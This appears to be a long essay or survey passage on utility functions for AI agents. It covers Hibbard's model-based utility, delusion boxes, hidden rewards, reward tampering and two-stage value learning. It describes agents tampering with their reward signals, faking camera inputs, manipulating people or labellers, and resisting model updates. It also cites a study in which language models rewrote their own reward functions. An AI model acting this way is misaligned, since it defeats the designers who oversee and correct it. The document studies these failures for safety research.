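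No procedure avoids this in general. The averages of $U$ and $1 - U$ add to 1, so if a machine could approximate both from below, it could also approximate both from above. It could then compute the posterior weights to any accuracy, which is not possible in general. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves a similar result for prediction. The probability that Solomonoff's mixture gives to a string is lower semicomputable, but the conditional probability of what comes next, which is also a ratio, is only limit-computable. Heinisch called these two levels "enumerable" and "approximable". She tentatively preferred the environment-specific form because it keeps the utility functions enumerable.

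The difficulty arises only because utility is expressed as a function of histories. The history-based agent divides by $\xi(h)$ to obtain $u(h)$, then multiplies by $\xi(h)$ when choosing an action. The program-based rule needs only the numerator of that quotient, which a machine can approximate from below.

This limits how far the general theory of history-based utility applies to Mennen's agent. Wyeth and Hutter's computability theorem assumes that the utility function is lower semicomputable, and the averaged utility function generally is not. They leave utility functions at higher levels of uncomputability to future work.

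Some programs stop returning percepts after a given history. If $U$ scores them, the designer can average their utilities in the same way, using the semimeasure loss in place of $\nu(h)$. This works under the death reading, because the designer can assign any utility to a history that ends. Under the ignorance reading, such a history must have the same utility as its worst continuation, which may differ from the average over the stopped programs.

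### Hidden rewards and regret

Kosoy found a parallel result in reinforcement learning with rewards that the agent does not perceive. In her example, Alice lives in Dominica and donates to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa. She cares about that outcome, though she usually does not see it.

The obvious way to handle such a reward is to replace it with its expected value. After a history $h$, let $b_h(s)$ be the probability that the agent gives to the hidden state $s$, taking into account its uncertainty about which environment it is in. If $r(s)$ is the hidden reward, the substitute is

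$$\hat r(h) = \sum_s b_h(s)\, r(s)$$

Kosoy calls this the perceived effective reward. The substitution does not change any policy's expected total reward, for the same reason that the two agents in the lemma agree.

But the substitution does not preserve Bayesian regret, the expected shortfall of the agent against a reference agent that knows the true environment from the start. In the choice between digging and quartz without the probe, the reference agent under $U$ digs in D and takes the quartz in P, so it expects 5/6. The ordinary agent digs in both and expects 2/3, so its regret is 1/6. Under the averaged function, the history "dig, see a diamond" is worth 2/3 even in P. The reference agent therefore digs in P too, although it knows that the ground there holds only a picture, and the ordinary agent's regret is zero.

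| | Program-based $U$ | Averaged $u(h)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of the agent | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Expected utility of the reference agent | 5/6 | 2/3 |
| Regret | 1/6 | 0 |

Researchers use regret to prove that an agent learns. If an agent's average regret per cycle shrinks towards zero, its average reward must be approaching that of an agent that knew the truth from the start. This is impossible in Kosoy's example, where no observation can distinguish two hypotheses that have different best actions. Suppose that one of two levers yields a hidden reward of 1 in every cycle, the other yields 0, and the agent considers both arrangements equally likely. Whatever it does, it expects a total of 500 after 1,000 cycles, while an agent that knew the right lever would get 1,000. With the perceived effective reward, each lever yields 1/2, both agents get 500, and the regret is zero. A proof of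 low regret in the transformed problem would be correct, but it would not show that the agent had learned anything about the reward its designer intended.

Averaging over hidden states does not cause this problem when the agent can see its reward. *Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models* (2025) studies environments with hidden states in which the reward is a known function of the observation. The agent still computes an action's expected reward by averaging over its belief, but it always knows what reward it has received. Regret over $T$ cycles can then grow roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is 100 for 10,000 cycles, compared with 5,000 for the levers.

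Kosoy also notes that the perceived effective reward is a more complicated function than the hidden reward it replaces, so a general-purpose learning algorithm that ignores the function's special structure may need much more computation. Her remedy is to admit only reward functions that some experiment could estimate, which rules out the levers.

Researchers have since studied hidden rewards in monitored Markov decision processes, in which a separate process, such as a human supervisor or a sensor, determines whether the agent sees its reward. The reward exists even when the agent does not see it. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls such a problem solvable if some policy is optimal for every reward function that the agent cannot distinguish from the true one. It calls the problem hopeless if every policy is optimal for at least one of these functions,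 as happens when the agent never observes any rewards.

An agent without a prior cannot average over hidden rewards. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that instead assumes the lowest possible value for any reward it can never observe. In the paper's example, going up leads to gold and going left leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent never sees what happens on the left. Their agent goes up. Suppose the snake is worth −1, the gold 0.5 and the treasure 1. An agent whose prior gives the treasure a probability of 0.9 expects 0.8 on the left, so it goes left. If the snake is there, the agent gets 1.5 less than it would have from the gold and never observes the loss.

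During learning, a pessimistic agent may give up on a reward that is merely hard to observe. Kazemipour and colleagues alternate pessimism with a second procedure that only tries to observe every observable reward. They prove that the combined algorithm comes close to the best worst-case policy after a bounded number of mistakes, even if some rewards can never be observed. The algorithm must keep track of whether a number is an observed reward or a stand-in for one, and the averaged utility function discards that information.

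### What program-based utility adds

If program-based utility adds no new behaviour, its advantage is that it keeps values separate from beliefs. A designer can specify that a real diamond is worth 1 and a picture is worth 0, then change the prior, or the method of approximating it, without changing the utility function. Two people who agree on these values but disagree about how common pictures are can share $U$, though they would need different utility functions over histories.

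Program-based utility also makes success a fact about the world. The dug-up image has an averaged utility of 2/3, but in each program the agent has either found a diamond or not, and someone who inspected the ground could tell which.

Separating the prior from the utility function helps most when an agent makes a mistake. Suppose an agent leaves a diamond in the ground because its utility function scores the history at 1/3. It may have thought there was a 1/3 chance that the diamond was real and valued a real one at 1, in which case it needs a better prior. Or it may have thought the chance was 2/3 and valued a real one at 1/2, in which case it needs a different utility function. The score is 1/3 either way, so we can't tell from it which one to fix.

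## Does valuing a learned model stop an agent from deceiving itself?

A designer who defines utility over environment programs has to decide how to score every program in the mixture. With Hibbard's model-based utility, the agent instead learns the single program that best explains its history, and the utility function scores only that program's internal states.

Hibbard wanted an agent that would have no use for a delusion box, and he took the idea from his own motives. While writing, he couldn't see his dogs, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged them to be reasonably happy. He based that judgement on his mental model of the house, so he had a reason to avoid delusions that would make the model inaccurate. Films also deceive his senses, but he knows they are make-believe, so they don't change his beliefs about the dogs.

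### Scoring one learned model

Hibbard's hypotheses are stochastic programs, which can make random choices. He recommends Markov decision processes and dynamic Bayesian networks, both standard kinds. A Markov decision process lists a world's possible states and the probability of moving from one to another after each action. A dynamic Bayesian network divides the state into variables and has a rule for how each variable depends on the others. One program of either kind can describe a noisy world, whereas deterministic programs can do so only as a weighted mixture.

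After a history $h$, the agent selects the program

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_{q} P(h \mid q)\, 2^{-|q|}$$

where $|q|$ is the length of $q$ and $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that $q$ returns the observations in $h$ when it receives the actions in $h$. Suppose a program returns 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. For the observations 1, 0, 1, $P(h \mid q)$ is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that returns each symbol with probability 0.5 gets 0.125, so the agent selects it if it is even one bit shorter. With a longer history, the fit to the data matters more and the length matters less.

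Call the selected program $q_0$. The agent can't see its internal states, so it averages over them:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\, u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

Here $z$ is one possible sequence of internal states, and $u_{q_0}(h, z)$ is the score if that sequence occurred. If a living patient scores 1 and a dead patient scores 0, and $q_0$ gives a probability of 0.9 that a patient with a faulty monitor is alive, the history has value 0.9.

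The result is still a function of actions and observations, as we would expect from Heinisch's equivalence lemma, but the agent computes it from the model, so nobody has to write it down. Hibbard shows that the computation is finite for both recommended kinds of program. No known algorithm finds the best program, so a practical agent would search a limited set and accept an approximation.

Relying on one program can make an agent ignore its uncertainty. In the earlier example, the agent gives a probability of 2/3 to program D, where a diamond lies in the ground, and 1/3 to program P, where the ground holds only a picture. Hibbard's agent selects D and plans as if D were certain. It would dig even if it could have a piece of quartz worth 0.8 instead, and it would have no reason to probe the ground first. Mennen's agent values digging at 2/3, so it would take the quartz. A single program can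 represent the uncertainty only by including a random choice between diamond and picture, and the prior penalises the extra length.

### Binding a description to the model

The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned a model, so the function can't refer to the model's variables by name. Hibbard distinguishes three cases by how much the designer knows about the environment. If the designer knows it completely, as in chess, they can program both the model and the utility function from the start. If the designer knows nothing, a model-based utility function is impossible. The physical world is in between, because people know a good deal about what it contains but can't program a complete model of it.

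For that middle case, Hibbard's utility function contains descriptions, called specifications, that the agent matches to structures in the learned model. A specification could use text, images, sounds, tables of numbers or mathematics. For example, a designer could specify a person with a name and address, a physical description and recordings. A utility function might then be 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, if the agent can find both John Smith and his health in its model. Hibbard assumes that matching algorithms exist and does not describe them, although he points to research on recognising people and objects.

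If nothing in the model matches, the agent either fails or keeps learning in case a match appears. A wrong match is harder to notice because the agent still has a well-defined utility function to pursue. If the description of a patient's health matches the variable for the monitor's reading, valuing the model does not protect the agent against the faulty monitor.

Hibbard argues that ignorance of the environment is a problem for other designs too. A designer who knows nothing about the environment can't choose a good function of the observations. Relying on a reward signal also takes what Hibbard considers significant knowledge, because the designer must know that the rewards from the environment accurately indicate what the agent should do.

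### An agent that has to keep looking

Hibbard's first example is a world of three bits, $s$, $r$ and $v$, which change at every step:

- $s_t = r_{t-1}$ xor $v_{t-1}$, except that with probability 0.01 the result flips
- $r_t = s_{t-1}$
- $v_t = r_{t-1}$

The operation xor returns 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. The agent sees $s$ and $v$ but never $r$. One of its actions replaces both observations with values the agent chooses, which is a simple delusion box. Another action, $a$, has no effect on the world. The agent scores 1 in each step where $a$ equals $r$, so its task is to keep track of $r$.

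Without flips, the bits either all stay at 0 or go through a cycle of seven steps:

| Step | $s$ (seen) | $v$ (seen) | $r$ (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

During training, the agent's only aim is to learn a model. It sees the same pair of bits in steps 1 and 4, but different pairs follow, so the visible bits alone don't determine what comes next. If it turns the box on for a few steps and then off again, the cycle is usually at the step it would have reached had the box stayed off, so something the agent doesn't observe must keep advancing while the box is on. The shortest explanation needs three hidden variables. Hibbard's program tried 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle.

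He argues, but does not prove, that the agent is very likely to learn the right model. For instance, if the random flips happened to coincide with the agent's use of $a$, the agent could learn a model in which $a$ causes them. Once the agent has the right model, the description "not observed" fits only $r$. The description would fail in a world with no unobserved variable, or with several.

An agent that keeps looking always knows the hidden bit, because $r_t$ equals $s_{t-1}$, which it saw in the previous step. (In a later book, Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, gives its accuracy as 0.99, but his equations imply certainty. The figure of 0.99 is the accuracy of a forecast of $s$ one step ahead.)

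An agent that turns the box on has to forecast $r$ from the last state it saw, without knowing which flips have happened since. A flip passes from bit to bit and changes $r$ in four of every seven later steps. Let $m$ be the number of unseen steps in which a flip would have changed the present value of $r$. Two such changes cancel out, so the forecast is right whenever the number of these flips is even. The probability of an even number minus the probability of an odd number is $(0.99 - 0.01)^m$, and the two probabilities add up to 1. The forecast is therefore right with probability

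$$\frac{1 + 0.98^m}{2}$$

| Unseen steps | $m$ | Probability of a correct forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 0.96 |
| 35 | 20 | 0.83 |
| 70 | 40 | 0.72 |
| 175 | 100 | 0.57 |

In the long run the blind agent does no better than chance. It also gains nothing from the box, because its utility depends on $r$ and not on what it sees. Hibbard uses these two facts to prove that the agent will not use the box. If its utility depended on the observed values of $s$ and $v$, it could use the box to set them to whatever scored highest.

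But the agent has only a slight preference against turning the box on for a single step, because it loses little useful information by doing so. Its next forecast is right with probability 0.99 instead of 1, and after that it is as well informed as before. If the utility function also added 0.02 for each step with the box on, an occasional blind step would be worthwhile.

### Where the argument stops

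In Hibbard's second example, the agent scores 1 when its previous action matches a bit that it can see. The bit keeps its value for four steps, and then a coin toss decides the next value. Hibbard calculates that an agent that keeps looking averages 0.875, because it knows the bit in three steps out of four and guesses in the other, while an agent that keeps the box on averages 0.5. However, the agent needs to look only once every four steps, just after the coin toss, and loses nothing by using the box in the other three. The example therefore shows only that the agent won't use the box all the time.

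Hibbard generalises from the two examples that an agent with a model-based utility function does better when it estimates the hidden variables more accurately, and that it needs to observe them to do so. He says he has shown this by example and has not proved it for any broad class of agents. In both examples, the agent's actions do not affect the variable it cares about, so the calculation could be different for an agent that has to change the world as well as track it.

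He also concedes that the argument fails in a deterministic world. Once the agent has an accurate model, it can forecast everything and has no reason to keep observing. It would then be indifferent to the box, and a small saving in energy could lead it to choose the box. This isn't necessarily self-deception, because the agent would still be pursuing the real variable and its forecasts would still be right. But an agent with a wrong model could be just as confident, and it would have cut itself off from the evidence that could correct it.

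In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard replies that our universe is fundamentally stochastic, so no agent can predict it perfectly. But the amount of randomness matters. If flips in the three-bit world happened once in a million steps, a forecast after 35 unseen steps would be right 99.998% of the time, and the agent would have almost no reason to look.

Errors in the model are also errors in the utility function. Hibbard's example is an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself in the head while trying to dry its hair. The agent could make this mistake even if its observations were undistorted.

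Hibbard proves that an agent will not rewrite its utility function to reward self-delusion, because it judges any rewrite by its current utility function. The proof assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, changes its policy only for a strict improvement, and runs a program that the environment can neither read nor alter. As he notes, the proof does not depend on the utility function being model-based. It also implies that an agent with a bad utility function would not correct it.

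Heinisch's lemma against delusion boxes requires the designer to recognise in advance which environments contain a box. Hibbard's agent learns by experiment that one of its actions overrides its observations, so its designer does not need to have thought of the box. But the designer must write a description that picks out the right variable in a model nobody has seen yet.

### Rewarding beliefs

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues aimed to state the conditions under which such designs work, and noted that Hibbard had solved the delusion box problem only in specific cases. They distinguish tampering with a reward function from tampering with its input, the information it receives about the world. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stop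 driving. The car's reward function is intact, but its input is false.

Causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show which variables can affect which others, can be used to analyse an agent's incentives. An agent can have a reason to influence a variable for the sake of reward only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to its reward. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive, but it can't establish that one exists.

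In one example, an agent on a grid should push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area. The agent sees four tiles at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. It can visit a special tile to add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to the camera lens. The agent gets the highest reward by covering all four tiles with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

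One remedy is a reward function that depends on the whole history of actions and observations. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, the function can reward the agent only while it follows that policy. In the grid, it would reward an agent that goes up, then right, and then stops. Everitt and colleagues consider this impractical, because anyone who could write such a reward function could more easily program the policy itself.

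Their other remedy develops Hibbard's idea. An agent that plans with a predictive model keeps a belief state, which summarises what it has learned about the hidden state of the world. A belief-based reward function takes this summary as input, so the agent gets no reward for a diamond it knows is fake. In the grid, the agent starts with an undistorted view and can restore it later, so training the model to predict observations encourages it to represent where the real diamonds are.

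The predictive model may change when the agent learns or tampers with it. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and its successor might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function would then favour the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. An agent that foresees this may try to preserve its current model, even against further training. Everitt and colleagues show that this incentive disappears if the agent plans as though its current model will guide all its later actions. This result requires that the reward function stay fixed and that the model affect the world only through the agent's actions.

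Even then, belief-based rewards prevent input tampering only if the reward function interprets the belief states correctly. Otherwise the agent can seek out beliefs that the function misinterprets, which is Hibbard's matching problem again. The observations must also sometimes reveal whether the task is going well. Training a model to predict observations does not push it to track a patient's condition if that condition never affects the observations.

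An agent that plans with beliefs can still have an incentive to tamper with its reward signal if it collects an external reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) analyses an agent that chooses the best action for each belief state but can also rewire its reward signal. Rewiring guarantees the same high reward in every later step, so under the paper's assumptions it beats every plan that leaves the signal alone. The agent may know exactly what it has done to the signal, but its objective gives it no reason to avoid doing so.

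### Tests on trained agents

Deception through a camera has already happened in practice. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) cites a robotic gripper that learned to position itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped it.

In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents received a bounded reward for staying satisfied, but they could also tamper with the signal by filling it directly. They did so in all 80 runs. In one setting, agents solved the task in 1 of 20 runs when they could tamper and in all 20 when they could not. In another, they solved it in none of the 20 runs with tampering available and in all 20 without it. An optimal policy, calculated separately, tampered once or twice and still reached the goal, which suggests that much of the failure came from the way the agents learned.

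*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports a similar collapse for reward functions found by automated search. All 20 runs solved the task when the shortcut was unavailable, but only 4 did when it was available. Late in training, the agents used the shortcut in 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from random choice. The shortcut damaged learning, but these numbers are weak evidence that the agents were seeking it out.

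The evidence for language models is weaker. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained models on tasks that were progressively easier to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward functions in new environments, though less than 1% of the time. The review notes that such a training sequence may not arise naturally.

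All of these agents earned reward from a signal. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) instead defines harm by what happens to a person, never by a report of it. The paper, named for computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI should care for people as a mother cares for her child, tests this approach in a small simulated world where people get thirsty and the water may be poisoned. The trained networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes, even when their own tasks offered a higher reward. But Balogh supplied the definition of harm and a correct model of what each action leads to, so the experiment corresponds to Hibbard's case of a fully known environment. Trials with falsified reports showed that the result also depends on honest evidence about the person.

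Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, come closer to Hibbard's proposal. They build on the principle, which they trace partly to him, that an agent should judge changes to itself by its current values. The agent first learns a reward model and a value function, which estimates future reward, from experience that contains no cheating. When it later receives a surprising reward, it trains two copies of its policy, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both with its current estimates and discards the experience if the copy that learned from it scores lower.

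If these estimates are always within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, the method rejects any experience that would lower true performance by more than $2\varepsilon$. In four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, it performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while ordinary learners exploited the flaws. The method made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. In the one task where Opryshko and colleagues tried it without the initial honest experience, it did no better than an ordinary learner.

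In a simpler design, the researchers froze the reward model after the initial training and let the agent maximise its output, with no check on new experience. This agent matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. But in one of those five, a task with a simulated ant, the policy in one run out of ten exploited errors in the frozen model. Its predicted return rose far above anything achievable while its true performance collapsed. An agent that maximises its own learned estimate of reward can therefore deceive itself without tampering with its inputs.

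The Tomato Watering task includes a delusion box. The agent should water tomatoes that dry out at random, but if it steps on a certain tile, a bucket covers its view and every tile looks like a watered tomato. Opryshko and colleagues' method avoided the bucket only when they gave it a transition model (which predicts the next state) that tracked the real tomatoes. They compare this to a person in virtual reality who still knows where their body is.

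Hibbard's agent would have to learn such a model for itself. Opryshko and colleagues replaced the supplied transition model with a learned one in another task. The learned model worked as well as the real environment, but nothing in that task distorted the agent's view. Their experiments leave open whether an agent that learned its model with the bucket in reach would represent the tomatoes or only the picture of them.

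## What is gained by learning the world first and human values second?

A problem with Hibbard's model-based utility function is that the designer has to describe what matters before the agent has a model to match the description to. He reversed this order in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012). A first agent only learns a model of the world, including the people in it. A second agent then uses that model to estimate what each person values, combines the estimates into a utility function and acts on it. Hibbard developed the design in chapter 7 of *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*.

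Hibbard wanted agents to learn human values because people describe their own values badly. In one experiment he cites, men chose between photographs of two women's faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Many of the men then explained why they preferred it. Hibbard expected statistical learning to do better than written rules, as it had in machine translation. But only a powerful agent could learn human values accurately, and a powerful agent is not safe until it has learned them. The two stages are meant to solve this circular problem.

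### How an agent can influence its own goal

A utility function that an agent computes from a learned model is an approximation, so its designers will want the agent to keep improving it. Suppose an agent planning a town's land estimates that the residents value a car park at 0.8 and a garden at 0.5, and that another month of observation would change these figures to 0.2 and 0.9. After that month the agent would build the garden, which its current estimates value at only 0.5. If it judges the month by those estimates, it prefers to skip the observation and build the car park. Hibbard calls this an inconsistency between an agent's utility function and its definition. Stuart Armstrong calls one form of it motivated value selection.

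An agent that treats the residents' values as an unknown fact avoids this problem. It gains from the observation, just as the agent that was unsure about the diamond gained by probing the ground. But if its utility depends on what people will say or feel later, it can raise its utility by changing the people. Hibbard acknowledges that his own 2001 proposal had this weakness. It rewarded AI systems for the happiness they recognised in faces, voices and body language, so a system might have altered people so that they expressed more happiness.

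Both problems arise when an agent acts while its goal still depends on what happens next. Hibbard's first agent can't exploit that dependence because it does not act.

### A first agent that only reports a model

The first agent, $\pi_{model}$, consists of one equation. From the history $h_m$ of its training period, it selects and reports the program

$$\lambda(h_m) = \arg\max_{q} P(h_m \mid q)\, 4^{-|q|}$$

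This is Hibbard's earlier selection rule with a steeper penalty for length. In his language for finite stochastic models, one valid program can be the beginning of another, so there can be up to $2^n$ programs of length $n$. With weights of $2^{-n}$, each length could contribute 1 and the total could be infinite. With weights of $4^{-n}$, each length contributes at most $2^{-n}$ and the total is at most 1.

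A finite search is enough to find the best program. A program that stores all the observations in a table reproduces the history with certainty. If it is 1,000 bits long, it scores $4^{-1000}$. Every longer program scores lower, so the agent needs to check only programs of up to 1,000 bits. There are about $2^{1001}$ of these, far too many to check in practice.

The model has to cover how the world responds to actions, but the first agent isn't allowed to act. Hibbard therefore assumes many surrogate agents, AI systems of roughly human-level ability that act in its place. Each surrogate talks to only one person and never to another surrogate, so none can build a model of society. The first agent watches these conversations, as well as people interacting with each other and with physical objects.

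The designers have some control over the accuracy of the second agent's initial utility function because they choose how long the training period lasts and how much computing power the first agent gets. However, Hibbard gives no rule for deciding when the model is good enough, and a longer training period would not fix every weakness in it. The surrogates only do what human-level systems in separate conversations can do, so the history contains no example of an agent able to reshape a whole society, and the model has to extrapolate to the actions that matter most.

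Hibbard's central proposition is that the first agent will report its model accurately and take no unintended actions. He treats $P(h_m \mid q)\,4^{-|q|}$ as the agent's implicit utility function and the report as its only action. The history is complete before the agent computes its report, so the report cannot change the history, and the agent can increase its utility only by finding a better model. The history may contain enough information to predict how people will use the report, but the agent makes no predictions, so it cannot choose a report for its effects.

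Hibbard says the result may seem obvious but is worth proving because unintended behaviour is subtle. The result rests on the strong assumption that the agent computes the exact maximum, whereas a trained approximation could have internal processes that the equation doesn't describe. It also rests on the strong assumption that the computation affects the world only through the report. The proposition doesn't cover the safety of the surrogates, which Hibbard assumes, or what happens when somebody uses the model.

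### A second agent that consults modelled people

The second agent, $\pi_{act}$, receives the reported model $q_m$ and its designers' list $D$ of the people alive when it starts. To find out how person $d$ values a possible future, it questions the modelled $d$ through the same channel of language and images the surrogates used. So nobody has to find the person's values inside the model, which Hibbard says people do not know how to do.

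In the simplest version, the agent asks the modelled person at the end of an imagined future to rate their recent experience from 0 to 1. The model is random, so it can produce several answers, and the agent averages them:

$$u_d(z') = \frac{\sum_{z''} P(z'' \mid z')\, w(z'')}{\sum_{z''} P(z'' \mid z')}$$

Here $z'$ is the sequence of the model's internal states in that future, $z''$ is a continuation in which $d$ answers within a time limit, and $w(z'')$ is the answer. Suppose $d$ answers 0.9 with probability 0.6, answers 0.3 with probability 0.2 and otherwise does not answer. The estimate is (0.54 + 0.06)/0.8 = 0.75.

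This version would still reward the agent for altering $d$, because the future $d$ gives the rating. Hibbard therefore has the present $d$ rate the future. The agent runs two copies of the model, one at the end of the training period and one at the end of the imagined future. It gives the present $d$ an interactive tour of the future in pictures and sound, and then asks for a rating. If $z_m$ is a sequence of internal states that fits the training history, the rating is

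$$v_d(z') = \sum_{z_m} P(z_m \mid h_m, q_m)\, \frac{\sum_{z''} P(z'' \mid z_m)\, w(z'')}{\sum_{z''} P(z'' \mid z_m)}$$

where each $z''$ now continues $z_m$ and includes the tour. Changing people in the future no longer changes who does the rating.

The agent then combines the ratings into a utility for each possible history $h'$:

$$u(h') = \sum_{z'} P(z' \mid h', q_m)\, \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{d \in D} f(v_d(z'))$$

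The outer sum averages over hidden states, as in any model-based utility function. The function $f$ rises more steeply at low ratings, so the agent gains more by helping people who are worse off. With $f(v) = \log_2(1 + v)$, for example, raising a rating from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.13, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.08. Hibbard also considered maximising the lowest rating, following the philosopher John Rawls, but then one person who could never be satisfied might leave the agent with nothing to improve.

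People who die keep their place on the list with a rating of 0. Otherwise the agent could benefit from a death. If three people rate a future at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the plain average is 0.7. If the third person then dies, dropping them would raise the average to 0.9, while counting them as 0 lowers it to 0.6.

Hibbard says he can't prove that the second agent avoids all unintended behaviour, but he argues that it will not cause human extinction, because every sane person gives extinction nearly the lowest possible rating. This argument rules out plans that are certain to end in extinction, but not plans that only risk it. Suppose everyone rates the present course at 0.7, and some plan would raise this to 0.8 with a 1% risk of extinction. The plan's expected rating is about 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.79, which is above 0.7, so the agent adopts it.

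### Hibbard's comparison with Russell

Computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* bases safe AI on three principles. Hibbard (2019) compared these principles with his own design in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* and saw the agreement as a form of vindication.

| Russell's principle | Hibbard's counterpart |
|---|---|
| The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences | The second agent maximises a sum of modelled people's utilities |
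| The machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are | The agent knows nothing about preferences until it has learned a model, and does not act before then |
| Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them | The agent learns its model from its interactions with the environment, including people |

The two designs also consult people in similar ways. Russell suggests that people could watch films of possible future lives and state their preferences, while Hibbard prefers interactive tours. Hibbard concedes that his paper did not cite research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour, and that the function $f$ is "a hack".

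Hibbard's agent matches Russell's second principle least closely. Russell advises always giving some probability to every logically possible preference, and Hibbard replies that his agent does this through Bayesian logic. But the agent plans with only the most probable program, so it ignores the other possibilities until it relearns its model. The second agent waits for a model before it acts, so it begins with a definite estimate of everyone's values and may have little reason to ask the real people.

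### Whether the answers express a person's values

The design needs the model to contain people whom the agent can question one at a time. A program that predicts well need not keep a separate, complete record of each person. It might use one set of rules for many similar people, or leave a person's private life undetermined until something depends on it, as in Wyeth's example of a distant village. Hibbard replies that the agent needs only the model's predictions of what each person would say, however the model produces them, so it need not find a person inside the program. But the agent asks about futures that no real person has visited, so the training history provides no direct check on the predicted answers.

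Even a perfect prediction of someone's behaviour may not reveal their values. A man who buys cigarettes every day may value smoking, or he may value his health and fail to act on it. His purchases would be the same either way. The agent could ask him, but the experiment with the photographs suggests that people can sincerely report preferences they don't have.

Hibbard answers this in two ways. First, the modelled people judge a very large number of particular futures, which he expects to work better than asking them to state their values in general terms. Second, averaging over many people filters out individual inconsistencies. If each rating had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 10,000 people would have an error of about 0.002. But averaging would not reduce an error that everyone shared, such as overrating comfort. Hibbard also grants that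 people on a tour see a future without living in it, so harms that the tour doesn't show would not lower that future's rating.

### When the agent relearns human values

Human values change, and Hibbard thinks AI systems that ran the world according to outdated values would be a catastrophe. He asks whether we would want the prejudices of past centuries to govern us now. The second agent must therefore relearn its model, its estimates of people's values and the list $D$ from time to time. As one option, he suggests letting the people already on the list decide by consensus who joins it.

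Relearning brings back the situation that the two stages were meant to avoid, because the agent is now acting in the world and so influences the data that will define its next utility function. Hibbard builds the updates into the agent's definition, so the agent does not evaluate them as actions. As in the remedy of Everitt and colleagues, the agent also plans as though its current utility function will guide all its later actions, so it has no reason to block an update. But an agent whose learned model included its own program might foresee an update, and Hibbard prefers a later design in which the agent models itself.

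Human values can also drift without the agent trying to influence them. Suppose the agent introduces a convenient service that makes people more passive. Its utility depends on how the earlier population rates the result, so it did not do this to make people easier to please. But the next update will use the passive population's ratings. The only safeguard is whether the earlier people would have objected to the change. In 2019 Hibbard raised the question of how people would rate futures in which their values had changed, but left it open.

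### Learning the label instead of the thing

Abram Demski raised a different objection to separating the model from the goal. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, he considers a system that should build bridges. The system first learns a model of the world purely by prediction. It then learns a classifier from examples that people have labelled. The classifier sorts states of the model into bridge-building and everything else.

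This classifier, like the belief-based rewards of Everitt and colleagues, can reject a trick such as playing a video of a bridge in front of the camera, because the model contains no physical bridge. If the system later adopts a better model, it can train a new classifier on the original examples.

However, the labelling is part of the world too. The labels might mark successful bridge-building, or they might mark the situations that people recorded as positive examples for this system. The second hypothesis always fits the labels at least as well. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 examples, the intended hypothesis matches 990 labels and the second matches all 1,000. Adding negative examples doesn't help, because the second hypothesis matches whatever label each one receives. One commenter on Demski's post suggested that the system might therefore create scenes designed to make a person label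 them as bridges.

Demski tentatively suggests fixing this by having people judge the hypotheses as well as the examples. They could classify made-up cases set in worlds where nobody labels anything, since the two hypotheses disagree there. But the system would have to explain its learned model in terms people understand, which he considers a large problem in itself.

Hibbard's second agent defines value as what modelled people say, so it explicitly adopts the labelling process even though it doesn't train a classifier. Using present people as judges protects them from manipulation by later actions, but it doesn't protect the agent when what a person says differs from what the person cares about.

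### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents the most detailed recent design that separates modelling from acting. The proposed system, Scientist AI, consists of a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that answers questions with probabilities. It has no goals of its own. The paper proposes using it to help human scientists, check actions proposed by other AI systems, and support research on more capable AI. To keep a forecast from influencing what it predicts, such as the result of an election, the system can answer as if it did not exist.

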